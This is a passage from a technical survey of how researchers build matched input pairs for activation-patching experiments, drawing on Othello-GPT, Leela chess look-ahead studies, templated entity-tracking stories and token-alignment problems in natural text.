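| d3 c3 f5 e3 c2 (source) | white | c1, d2, d6, e6, f4, f6 |

The two lists contain the same five moves, each made by the same player, but White plays c3 and e3 in a different order. In the source, White's early c3 traps the black disc on d4 against the white disc on e5 and flips it. In the base, Black's f5 has already turned e5 black by the time White plays c3, so c3 doesn't trap d4. The two boards match on all other squares.

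If a transplant moves the colour of d4 from the source into the base, c5 should become illegal, and d2, d6 and f4 should become legal. A network that only tracked which squares had been played couldn't produce this change, because those squares are the same in both games. The last token is also the same, which makes it a good patch site.

If the source differs from the base only in the colour of d4, copying the source's whole list of legal moves gives the same result as moving the colour of d4. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs another five-move game in which d4 is white but other squares also differ from the base. A program can generate thousands of games and keep those where the hybrid board, which is the base with d4 turned white, has a different list of legal moves from both the base and the source.

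### Different routes to the same board

Different move orders can also lead to the same board, which players call a *transposition*. The games d3 c3 c4 e3 and c4 c3 d3 e3 both end with black discs on c4, d4 and d5 and white discs on c3, d3, e3, e4 and e5.

In the notation x = g(s, n), these two inputs have the same state s but a different surface form n, so they can serve as a same-state control. A transplant between them should not change the legal moves. If it does, the transplanted vector carried information about the route, such as which square Black played first, and later layers used it. The two move lists have the same length and the same last move, so neither confounds the control.

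A network that receives only the current board has no such control available, since two routes to one board give it identical inputs.

Transpositions also affect how researchers separate training games from test games. To check that Othello-GPT hadn't simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a version on 20 million games, leaving out every game with one of the four openings. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, even though the test included games with the missing opening. This rules out memorised move lists, but they note that some test boards may still have appeared in training through a different sequence of moves. Source and base pairs have the same problem, because it is easier to hold out move lists than boards.

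### Changing the state without a second game

Games that differ on only one square are hard to find, so Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of the board directly. They trained a probe with one hidden layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. Its error rate was as low as 1.7%, while a linear probe for the same three labels always had an error rate of at least 20%.

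To flip a disc, they adjusted the activation at the last move in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced the probe's error on the *edited* board, so that the probe would output the new colour. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers brought in information about the old board from earlier moves, so they started at layer 4 and repeated the edit at every later layer.

They scored each edit by comparing the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. They did this for 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't.

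| Edited boards | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edits worked at least as well on boards that no game can reach. In the phoneme network, by contrast, edits succeeded less often when the result could not occur in English. One likely reason is that the legality of an Othello move depends only on a few straight lines of discs, so the rule applies in the same way even if the rest of the board could not occur in a game. A pair that produces an impossible hybrid can therefore still be used if the hypothesis gives a definite prediction for the hybrid and the network can process it.

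Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg simplified the edit in 2023. They found that a linear probe works well on the same network if its labels are "belongs to the player to move" and "belongs to the opponent" instead of black and white. They could then flip a disc by pushing the activation along the probe's direction for that square. If it is Black's turn in one game and White's in the other, a black disc on the same square has opposite labels in the two runs, and a transplant would appear to change its colour. Pairing games of equal length without passes avoids this, because the same player is to move in both.

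A direct edit changes only the square the researcher chooses, but it relies on the probe's definition of that square and may produce a vector the network never computes on a real game. A transplant needs no probe and uses a vector the network did compute, but it also carries over every other difference between the two games.

Later studies do copy activations between board positions. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* does this in its grid-filling experiment, and *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* does it with tic-tac-toe boards. The most detailed published method for choosing the second board comes from chess.

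### Choosing chess boards with a weaker network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether Leela considers future moves before choosing its next one. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers studied only the network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters.

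The starting set was 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. In this work a "move" is one player's turn, so the first and third moves belong to the player solving the puzzle. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that a network can't solve at a glance. They compared Leela with a much weaker network of 390,000 parameters and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

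- The weaker network gives none of the solver's moves a probability above 10%.
- Leela gives each of the solver's moves a probability of at least 50%.
- The weaker network gives the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so the line is close to forced.

This left 22,500 puzzles. (Two follow-up papers, discussed below, describe the limits for the weaker network as 5% and 70%.)

Each puzzle is a base, and a program then looks for its source. It first generates a few hundred candidates, each with one of three edits:

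1. Add a pawn of either colour to an empty square.
2. Remove a pawn.
3. Move any piece other than a pawn to an empty square.

It discards illegal positions, such as those in which the player who has just moved is in check. The third edit moves a piece, which changes two squares but the location of only one piece, just as moving the coin between boxes changes only the coin's location.

The program then applies three filters:

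1. Leela's probability for the original winning move must fall below 10%. Otherwise the two boards call for much the same answer and a transplant would have little to change.
2. The weaker network's log odds for that move must not fall by more than 0.2. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 5% to about 4%. This filter removes edits that spoil the move in an obvious way, for example by placing an enemy pawn where it attacks the square the piece moves to.
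3. The position must not improve for the solver by more than 0.1 on Leela's own evaluation, which is its probability of winning minus its probability of losing. This removes edits that leave the original move sound but offer something far better, such as a queen that the solver can capture for free.

From the candidates that remain, the program picks the one that changes the weaker network's moves the least. The measure is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between its move probabilities on the original board, P, and on the edited board, Q:

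JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2.

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(m) ln(P(m) / M(m)) over all moves m. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

The chosen source is therefore a board that looks almost the same to a weak player but where the winning move no longer works. Jenner and colleagues reason that a simple rule of thumb would mostly not detect this difference, but a network that looked ahead would.

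### What the transplants showed

Jenner and colleagues applied noising to each pair by copying activations from the edited board into the run on the original puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. They then measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell.

In the example with the knight and the rook, the edit is on h6. In early layers, transplants at h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because only the input at h6 differed. In late layers, the largest effect was at g6, where the first move lands. This is also expected, because Leela computes a move's score from the squares it starts and ends on. But in the middle layers, the largest effect was at h4, where the rook would land two turns later.

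The same pattern held on average over the whole set. At layer 10, a transplant at the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the edited square and the first move's landing square, averaged only 0.55.

The comparison is strong because the 0.55 is the best of about 61 squares in each puzzle, while the 1.88 is for a single square that the hypothesis specified in advance. But the experiment has no hybrid prediction. It tests whether the winning move becomes less likely, not whether the patched network chooses a particular new move. The transplant therefore shows that the activation at h4 holds something that the network needs and that the edit changed, but not that this something is the third move.

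A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy. Blocking the transfer of information from the third move's square to the first move's square in a single attention head lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Together, these results make look-ahead the most natural explanation, though they don't reveal the algorithm.

### How selecting by behaviour limits the conclusion

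In the chess study, a program tries hundreds of edits and keeps the one that has the right effect on two networks, whereas in the coin story the researcher chooses a variable and edits it. The program finds useful pairs automatically, but selecting them this way affects what we can conclude from the results.

In every pair, Leela gives the winning move a probability of at least 50% on the original board and less than 10% on the edited one, so the log odds differ by at least 2.2. Replacing the activations of all 64 squares at once would have to produce that drop, so a large effect somewhere is guaranteed. The size of the effects is therefore weak evidence of how much a typical change to a chess position affects Leela's output.

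However, the selection doesn't guarantee *where* the effect appears. The filters don't refer to the landing square of the third move, and Jenner and colleagues say they set the cutoffs by looking at a few examples, without tuning them on the transplant results. The contrast between 1.88 and 0.55 is therefore much harder to attribute to selection than either number alone.

The results also come from an unusual set of positions. The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original 900,000, which were themselves tactical positions with one winning move. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. In the puzzles it kept, this usually happens because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the first two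 moves land on different squares, so the average effect would probably be lower for a more ordinary mix of puzzles.

The weaker network may also miss moves that can be found without look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could have learned many more rules of thumb, including subtle ones that need no look-ahead. The filter makes look-ahead more likely to matter, but the evidence that Leela uses it comes only from the location of the effect and the other experiments.

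Finally, the edits differ from pair to pair. One adds a pawn and another moves a bishop, but they all ruin the winning line. The pairs are therefore suitable for testing whether a network looks ahead, but not for testing whether it tracks the contents of a particular square, such as h6.

Each puzzle also had to be one that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues explain in the conference version of the paper that if Leela fails, it may be considering any of many wrong lines, so the researcher doesn't know which squares to look at. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) relaxed this requirement in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They read out a move choice from each of Leela's layers and collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output didn't. For these puzzles, the right line is known even though Leela gets the answer wrong.

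Leela already gives the winning move a low probability in these puzzles, so the earlier cutoff, which required that probability to fall below 10%, would let through edits that change almost nothing. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. Their program found a usable source input for 86% of these puzzles and for 88% of a comparison set that Leela solved.

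They then dropped puzzles in which the squares of interest coincide, for example when a later move lands on the edited square, because a transplant there would test two things at once. This left 5,597 of the 8,648 puzzles. Transplants at the third move's landing square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. In 86% of these puzzles, the effect was larger than 95% of those from transplants at random squares. The finding is therefore not limited to puzzles that Leela solves, although both sets were still selected using the weaker network.

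### Past boards as a confound

Leela's input normally contains the current board and the seven boards before it, so editing only the current board can make the history inconsistent. For example, if the edit puts a pawn on h6, no legal move leads from the previous board to the current one. A transplant might then carry the network's response to the inconsistent history as well as its response to the pawn.

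Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, repeating the current board, and inventing a legal history. In most positions Leela's output hardly changed. In some it changed a lot, and they couldn't tell why. They removed the problem by training Leela further until it gave the same output with and without a history. They used this version, which played as well as the original, for all their experiments and gave it only the current board.

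This makes the pairs clean, but the network Jenner and colleagues test is not quite the one people play against. They report that some attention heads seemed to do the same job as before the extra training, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

Sandmann and colleagues made the opposite choice. They kept the original network and gave the edited board the history of the unedited one. The source and base then have identical histories, so the only difference in the input is the edit itself, but the source contains a move that could not have happened. To check whether this mattered, they generated new pairs and repeated the transplants in two other ways:

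| Setting | Network | History in the base | History in the source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | original | real game | same as the base's | source's history doesn't lead to its board |
| First check | original | current board repeated | edited board repeated | neither history is a real game, and the edit appears in every board |
| Second check | retrained to ignore history | none | none | not the original network |

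All three settings gave the same qualitative results. Since each has a different weakness, an inconsistent history is unlikely to have produced the pattern in all of them. Comparing settings with different weaknesses would also suit other inputs that can't be edited cleanly.

### Longer lines of play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiment to the fifth and seventh moves, using the version of Leela that ignores history. For the fifth move, Cruz reused the original puzzles. For the seventh, he needed puzzles with a best line of exactly seven moves. These are rarer, so he loosened the filter to let the weaker network give the first move up to 20% probability, and dropped the condition on the opponent's reply. This gave 2,200 puzzles.

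In longer lines, two moves are more likely to land on the same square. A transplant at that square can't separate the moves, so the seventh move had to land on a different square from the solver's other moves. Cruz also sorted the puzzles by their pattern of landing squares. For example, 112 means the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while 123 means all three land on different squares.

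The effect of transplants at the fifth move's square depended heavily on the puzzle's pattern. It was strong in 11223 puzzles, moderate in 11234 puzzles, and barely present in 11233 puzzles. Averaging over all the puzzles would have hidden these differences, and the average would have depended on how many puzzles of each pattern passed the filter. The effect of the seventh move was small in most patterns, and Cruz suggests that this move is near the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

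Cruz also built pairs to test whether Leela considers two lines of play at once. In the base position, Leela had to give two different first moves at least 30% each and then be at least 70% confident of the next two moves in each line. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. The edited board had to pass all the filters for both lines, because an edit that ruined only one of them would favour the other from the start. Of more than 4 million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

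These pairs allow a more specific prediction than a drop in the winning move's log odds. If the landing square of line B's third move supports line B, a transplant there should make Leela *more* likely to start line A, and a transplant at line A's square should make it more likely to start line B. Cruz often found this pattern. If a transplant merely disrupted the network, there would be no reason to expect the favoured line to depend on which line's square it replaced.

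The evidence is weaker than for single lines. Each pattern for which Cruz shows results contains 36 to 111 puzzles, and the effects are smaller. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, Leela also gave the two first moves noticeably different probabilities, which may have weakened the effects further.

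## How are pairs built from templated stories?

A templated story is a text that a program writes by filling slots in fixed sentences. The program holds the full state, as it does for a board game, so it can compute the right answer to any question about either text in a pair. But the network's input is ordinary English, so the researcher has to control the wording as well as the state. Changing one line can also make a later line impossible, as in a list of Othello moves.

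### The procedure

1. **Sample a state.** The program draws a starting arrangement and a list of events, and accepts an event only if it is possible at that point in the story.
2. **Render it.** Fixed templates turn each fact and event into a sentence. The result is the base.
3. **Change one variable.** The program makes this change in the state or the list of events and leaves the text alone for now.
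4. **Recompute every dependent fact.** It replays all the events, rejects the change if one of them has become impossible, and renders the new version as the source.
5. **Check the token counts.** Using the tokeniser of the model under test, it confirms that the two texts line up token for token outside the edit.
6. **Check that the two answers differ.** If they don't, a successful transplant will look the same as one that did nothing.
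7. **Keep the pairs that the model answers correctly.** The model has to be right about both texts before a transplant between them can show how it reached its answers.

Suppose the base is:

"The lamp is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1, the drum is in Box 2. Move the lamp from Box 0 to Box 1. Put the fork into Box 0. The lamp is in Box"

The answer is 1. Four small edits show what the checks catch:

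| Edit | Effect on the rest of the story | Source's answer | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp moves to Box 2 instead of Box 1 | none | 2 | yes |
| The lamp starts in Box 2 | "from Box 0" has to become "from Box 2" | 1 | no, the answers match |
| The cup starts in Box 2 | none | 1 | no, the answers match |
| The story leaves out the move | none | 0 | no, the lengths differ |

The edit to the cup would work if the question asked about the cup.

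Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, built pairs for a similar task by changing either the starting box of the queried object or the destination of its last move. As in the lamp example, the starting box affects the answer only if the object never moves. They made 100 pairs with three boxes, three objects and two moves, and tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Transplants had a large effect at the last mention of the object or of the box it moved to, and this effect began to fade somewhere between layers 20 and 40. By then, later positions had presumably picked up the information.

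In these pairs the edited letter is also the answer, so the result can't show whether the network records the object's location or just copies a letter from the last sentence that names the object. The minimal source in the coin story has the same limitation.

The same study also shows what happens without step 4. In a more abstract task, the model reads a sequence of states (small letters) and actions (capitals), and an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. In the original sequence, action A leads from a to b and from c to d. Li, Raman and colleagues deliberately broke the rule in the altered version by replacing the c with an a, so that A leads from a to b in one place and from a to d in another. They found that the changed information didn't reliably reach the final token. But at the end of the sequence the model has to predict where A leads from a, which no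 longer has a single right answer, so it is hard to say what a successful transplant would have produced.

Even a one-character edit can change two facts. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to count letters in strings such as "vvczvc|v:", where the answer is 3 because v occurs three times before the bar. For their transplants, they changed one character before the bar. Replacing a v with a c lowers the count of v to 2 and raises the count of c to 3. In a string of fixed length, no edit can change only one count. The pair still works because the model only has to report the count of v.

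### Two texts that drain different beakers

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) carried out an early transplant between templated stories about beakers of coloured liquid. Their two texts differed in two state variables, and they relied on the choice of patch site to isolate one of them. They tested BART and T5, in which an encoder reads the whole text and a decoder then writes a continuation. They had trained both models further on such stories to predict the next instruction.

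Both texts open with the same description of every beaker. The base then ends with an instruction to drain all the liquid from, for example, beaker 1, and the source ends with the same instruction for beaker 2. The texts therefore differ in which of these two beakers is empty.

The template gives each beaker's description eight tokens ("the", the beaker's number word, "be", "aker", "has", the amount, the colour and a comma), so the description of beaker 2 occupies the same positions in both texts. Li, Nye and Andreas replaced the encoder's output at those positions in the base with its output from the source. They left the rest unchanged, including the output for the sentence that drains beaker 1.

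The hybrid prediction is that both beakers are now empty, so the decoder should not write an instruction that uses either of them. The table gives the share of continuations that fit each state, for BART and then T5:

| Run | Fits beaker 1 empty | Fits beaker 2 empty | Fits both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 96.2%, 93.0% | 21.6%, 40.8% | 20.4%, 37.9% |
| Source | 24.1%, 37.9% | 87.7%, 87.2% | 16.1%, 29.1% |
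| Base with transplant | 86.7%, 86.8% | 64.8%, 84.5% | 57.7%, 75.4% |

Without a transplant, 16% to 38% of continuations fit both beakers being empty, because many instructions use neither beaker. The transplant raised this to 57.7% for BART and 75.4% for T5. Copying the source's whole state can't explain the increase, because beaker 1 is full in the source, yet about 87% of continuations still treated it as empty.

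Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, object that the source always drains the beaker completely, so the word "drain" reveals the final state whatever the beaker held before. The transplanted vectors might encode only that an instruction drained this beaker, which a model could record without working out any amounts.

This objection narrows the experiment's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. The base also contains the word "drain", so the transplant must have carried something that ties the draining to beaker 2. Showing that the vectors hold the beaker's actual contents would require a source instruction whose result depends on the starting amount, such as draining one unit from a beaker that holds three.

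### Why this site can't work in a left-to-right model

The descriptions of the beakers come before the instruction to drain one of them. In BART's and T5's encoders, every position can attend to every other, so the vectors for "the second beaker" can include information from that later instruction, which isn't possible in a left-to-right model.

Write h_ℓ(i) for the activation at layer ℓ and position i. In a left-to-right model,

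h_ℓ(i) = F_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}(1), …, h_{ℓ−1}(i)),

where F_ℓ is the computation that layer ℓ performs. It takes nothing from positions after i. Suppose two texts first differ at token k. Their starting vectors match at every position before k, so the outputs of layer 1 match there too, and therefore so do those of layer 2 and every later layer. *Before the first changed token, all activations are identical in the two runs.*

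A transplant at such a position replaces a vector with an exact copy of itself, so the output can't change and the restoration score R is 0 however well the model tracks the beakers. A researcher who repeated the beaker experiment at the same site in a GPT-style model would see the transplant fail completely, but couldn't conclude anything about the model from that. The site is still useful for checking the code, since a change larger than rounding error means something has gone wrong, such as a misaligned position.

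In a left-to-right model, the patch site must be at or after the first changed token. Positions after the edit where both texts have the same word are especially useful, because the transplant there doesn't carry a different input word. The words of the final question usually meet this condition.

### The boxes dataset

Much of the later work on templated stories uses a dataset that Kim and Schuster designed to avoid giveaway words like "drain". Each story has seven boxes, which hold up to three objects each and start with two on average. The objects come from a list of 100 everyday nouns. Twelve operations follow, and each puts an object into a box, removes one or more objects, or moves them to another box. The program samples only operations that are valid at that point, and templates turn them into sentences.

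The design rules out several shortcuts:

- The objects have no usual place, unlike eggs, which often end up in a bowl.
- No operation empties a box outright, because a model could then ignore everything that had happened to the box before.
- No starting pattern, such as two objects in the first box and one in each of the others, appears in both the training and the test stories. A model therefore can't learn a pattern and fill in new nouns.

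The program generates a question about every box at the start and after each operation, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per story. But an operation affects at most two boxes, so many questions are about a box that no operation has affected. Copying the opening description answers these correctly, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which uses the same task, reports accuracy separately for each number of operations on the box.

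Kim and Schuster built the dataset to test answers rather than to supply pairs. Two stories drawn at random differ in almost everything, so a researcher who wants pairs has to edit a story and replay it. Even a small edit can break one of the dataset's rules. In one of their examples, Box 5 starts with a disk and a wire, the first operation moves a glass to Box 4, and the second puts a gift into Box 5. If the glass went to Box 5 instead, the gift would be the fourth object there, and the limit is three. The text never mentions this limit, so the new story would still make sense to a reader, but no other story in the dataset has four objects in a box.

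The edit also has to affect the box being asked about. If it changes a move's destination from one box to another, the answers for the other five boxes stay the same. Step 7 doesn't solve this problem, because some of the models that Kim and Schuster tested, including Flan-T5, mostly repeated the opening description. Such a model gets both texts right whenever no operation has changed the box's contents.

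### When the model works out what a box holds

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted these stories in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* to study how models handle the operations. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight model further trained on code, and also used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

The original stories include "Box 1 contains the apple" and end with "Box 1 contains", so a model can find the earlier phrase and copy what follows. Tang and colleagues wrote "The apple is in Box 1" instead. To keep the openings similar in length, they chose object names that are single tokens in the models they used, and in most of their datasets they put at least one object in every box at the start. Most of their questions end in "contains the", which excludes empty boxes because "the nothing" is not a possible answer.

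When a box holds two objects, they required only that the model's first word be one of them for the story to be used in a transplant. On stories with one Put operation, CodeLlama did this 91% of the time, but it gave the full list only 19% of the time. It usually named only the object from the opening or only the one that the operation added. So in roughly four out of five stories that pass this filter, the full answer is wrong. The filter suits a transplant that is scored on the first word, but passing it doesn't show that the model tracks everything in the box.

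A left-to-right model processes the story before the question identifies which box matters. It could keep an up-to-date record of all seven boxes, or it could collect the information it needs once it reaches the question. To find out which, Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the last word of the question, "the". One set predicted the location of every object in the story, and another predicted only whether an object was in the box in question. For objects mentioned in the story, the probes for all locations scored below 30% (chance was about 12%), while those for the one box scored nearly 90% (chance was about 50%).

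The record of a box might instead sit at the last operation that affected it. The probes found little sign of this. The table shows the share of a box's objects that they found, and the share of the objects they reported that were really there:

| Position of the probe | Model | Objects found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in an operation | Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 15% |
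| Box number in the question | CodeLlama-13B | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | CodeLlama-13B | 63% | 57% |

The models therefore seem to assemble the contents of a box only at the end. They also don't seem to apply the operations one by one across layers, because the probes could not read a box's previous contents in earlier layers than its final contents.

These results come from linear probes, and the probes at the operations used only the last layer. An earlier layer might hold a better record, or one in a form that a linear probe can't read. But if the finding is right, it matters a great deal for where to patch. A transplant at the full stop before the question would fail to move a box's contents, even in a model that always answers correctly, because the model wouldn't have worked them out yet.

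The wording of the stories may be part of the reason. Tang and colleagues suspect that models have little need to update a state when every operation names its object, because they can look up the names later. An instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2" names no object, so stories with such instructions might give a different result.

### Why removal is hard to pair

Pairs for the Put operation are easy to build. Tang and colleagues replaced every object in a story with a new one, which changes the answer but keeps the boxes and the rest of each sentence the same. In other pairs, they also shuffled the phrases to separate an object's name from its position in the list.

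Removal instructions cause more problems. Changing "Remove the jar from Box 2" to "Remove the jar from Box 3" makes the instruction impossible, because the jar isn't in Box 3. Changing the jar to a hat works only if the hat is already in Box 2. A removal also affects what the model leaves out of its answer, whereas transplants are best at finding activations that make some answer more likely.

There is a deeper problem as well. In the original dataset, each object appears only once. A model could handle removal in two ways:

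- *Local removal*: the jar is no longer in Box 2.
- *Global removal*: the jar is gone, whichever box the question asks about.

With only one jar in the story, both rules give the same answer to every question, so no pair of stories from the dataset can distinguish them, however carefully the researcher matches the texts.

### Evidence for global removal

Tang and colleagues first compared stories with and without a sentence that removes an object, either from the box in question or from another box. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the story, perhaps because it made the task clearer, so they measured the removed object's logit relative to the others. This relative logit fell in both cases. A purely local rule would not explain the drop when the object was removed from another box. But the drop was larger when the object was removed from the box in question, which suggests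 that the model also uses the box to some extent.

They then looked for a mark in the model's activations showing that an object had been removed. Probes could classify an object as present, removed or never there from either its name in the removal sentence or the box number after it, and were more accurate at the box number. To find out which mark the model uses, they erased the directions that the probes relied on, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object's name in an early layer often made CodeLlama list the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number had no such effect, so the model was not using the mark that the probes read more accurately.

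The position of the mark supports global removal. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the word "jar" comes before the box number. If another story is the same up to that word but continues with "from Box 3", the activations on "jar" are identical in both, so a mark there can't depend on which box the instruction names.

Tang and colleagues also transplanted the whole removal sentence, using pairs that tested whether the mark identifies the object to drop by its position in the list. The transplant produced the predicted answer only about 15% of the time. They conclude that position is not the main signal, and they haven't found the full mechanism.

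### Stories that separate the two rules

If models remove objects globally, they should fail on stories where the two rules disagree. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 stories of each of three types and counted how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone:

| Story | Right answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the instruction removes it from Box 0 | Box 3 still has the hat | 84% | 49% |
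| Box 0 and Box 3 each have a pill, and the instruction removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still has its pill | 56% | 27% |
| One instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and the next puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 has the peach | 62% | 1% |

The story with the hat has the highest failure rates but is the weakest evidence, because its instruction is impossible and a reader might reasonably take it as a mistake and remove the hat anyway. The story with two pills doesn't have this ambiguity. In the story with the peach, Llama's rate of 1% shows that a later instruction can override the mark in the larger model.

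Some failures may be ordinary omissions, since CodeLlama often leaves out one of two objects even when nothing has removed it. To check that the mark was responsible, Tang and colleagues erased it in the stories that had failed. With the best choice of layer, this restored the missing pill in 73% of cases for CodeLlama and 74% for Llama. It restored the peach in only 24% of cases for CodeLlama, probably because that story also requires the model to order the two instructions correctly.

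Duplicate objects also make it possible to build a legal minimal pair for removal. Take this base:

"The key is in Box 0, the vase and the key are in Box 1. Remove the key from Box 0. Box 1 contains the"

To make the source, the researcher changes the box in the removal sentence to Box 1. Both stories are possible and have the same length, but Box 1 still has its key only in the base. "Vase" is a correct first word for both, so the researcher should compare the logit of "key" instead. The text is identical in the two runs up to and including "Remove the key from Box", so any difference in that logit must come from the box number. If the model relies only on a mark on the word "key", the logit will hardly change.

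With pairs like this, the filter in step 7 can make a model look better at tracking individual boxes than it is. A model that removes objects globally will tend to leave the key out of its answer to the base, so a filter that requires complete and correct answers will discard the stories where global removal had the most influence. The researcher should therefore also report how many pairs the filter discarded and what the model answered in them.

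## What can be done when changing a fact in natural text also changes wording, length and position?

Templated stories line up token for token because a program writes them that way. In ordinary prose, a different fact usually needs different words. Take this base:

"Nora left the letter on the desk and went out to lunch. When Sam phoned to ask for it, she told him to check the"

Now suppose that the letter is in a locked drawer:

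"Nora locked the letter away in the bottom drawer and went out to lunch. When Sam phoned to ask for it, she told him to check the"

If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the two texts compare like this:

| | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 27 | 29 |
| Position of "desk" or "drawer" | 7 | 9 |
| Position of the first full stop | 13 | 15 |
| Distance from "letter" to the last token | 23 | 25 |
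| Likely continuation | desk | bottom drawer |

Code that copies activations by index would overwrite the vector for "went" with the vector for "drawer" at position 9. The distance from "letter" to the end also differs, as it would if someone had inserted filler text. "Left" is a much more common verb than "locked", so part of the difference between the runs may reflect how surprising the word is. The answers differ in length too, and a comparison of next-word scores would compare "desk" with "bottom".

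The edit can also change more than one fact. "Locked" implies that Sam needs a key and that Nora wanted to keep the letter safe, so the pair differs in several state variables, and realigning the tokens won't fix that.

A researcher who can rewrite the source should do so. Changing it to "Nora left the letter on the shelf" gives a minimal pair again. But researchers can't always choose the wording. The tokeniser determines how many tokens a drug name takes, a translated sentence has to follow the grammar of its language, and a newspaper article has the words its author chose.

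The last 20 tokens of the letter pair, from "and" onwards, are easy to align because they are the same in both texts, with each token two positions later in the source. The researcher can therefore copy the activation at "lunch" from position 14 in the source to position 12 in the base. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, so the copied activation may carry some trace of position 14. Llama and Qwen models apply position inside the attention calculation instead, so later layers process the copied activation as being at position 12, though it may still hold indirect traces of its old position. The source tokens "away" and "bottom" are harder to handle because they have no counterpart in the base.

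### Keeping only pairs of equal length

The simplest remedy is to discard every pair whose inputs don't line up. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What's in a Name?*, a study of how language models respond to drug names. Many drug names end in an affix that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. For each real name, such as "ampicillin", they made three altered versions: an invented stem with the real affix ("dimicillin"), the real stem with an invented affix, and a wholly invented name ("dimiglimto").

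The main transplant copies activations from a prompt about dimicillin into the same prompt about dimiglimto. If this raises the probability the model gives to the definition that fits "-cillin", the copied activations carried something the affix contributes.

A tokeniser may split these names into different numbers of tokens. Mo and colleagues therefore kept a set only if its four names had the same number of tokens as each other, and its four full prompts did too. They also required the probability of the target answer to be more than 0.1 higher for the real drug than for the wholly invented name. This left 168 sets covering 56 affixes, from a dataset of 653 drugs with about one drug per affix.

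Token length is probably not the only reason so few survived. In the multiple-choice task, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct showed no reliable difference between the real and the wholly invented name for 384 of the 653 drugs. The second requirement would have removed many of those drugs regardless of token length.

Exact alignment let Mo and colleagues compare neighbouring tokens. In Meditron3, a medical model, the peak effect on the target's probability was 0.176 at the last token of the drug name, 0.086 at the token before it and 0.004 at the first token. When an effect is this local, a misalignment of one token could halve the measured effect or hide it. OLMo showed a similar pattern across layers, with strong effects at the end of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10 and at the end of the prompt in later layers.

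The names that survive a filter may be unusual, so any filtering should be reported with the result. Mo and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task and found no significant link in any of them between how a name splits into tokens and how much the model relies on its affix, so a large distortion of that kind is less likely.

Researchers also have to rerun the filter for each model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. GPT-2 small always gave a valid answer, but Llama-3-8B never did, because its tokeniser splits a year into three digits and then one, which doesn't fit a prompt ending in two digits.

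Even when two names have the same number of tokens, the tokens may not correspond. One name might split just before its affix and the other in the middle of it, so their second tokens would cover different parts of the word.

### Padding the shorter text

The researcher can keep pairs of unequal length by adding meaningless padding tokens to the shorter text until the lengths match. Two padding tokens before "Nora" in the base would move "desk" to position 9, where "drawer" is in the source, and align everything after it. But they would also move "letter" from position 4 to position 6, where it no longer matches the source. Padding in the middle of the sentence could align both ends, but it would interrupt the text.

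Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, compared multiple-choice prompts that ask for the correct options with prompts that ask for the wrong ones. These pairs differ in the task rather than in a fact about the world, but the alignment problem is the same. Each prompt ends with an extra marker token that the model never saw in training. The researchers padded the shorter instruction at the front so that the marker had the same index in both prompts, then swapped the activations at the marker over a range of layers. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the swap.

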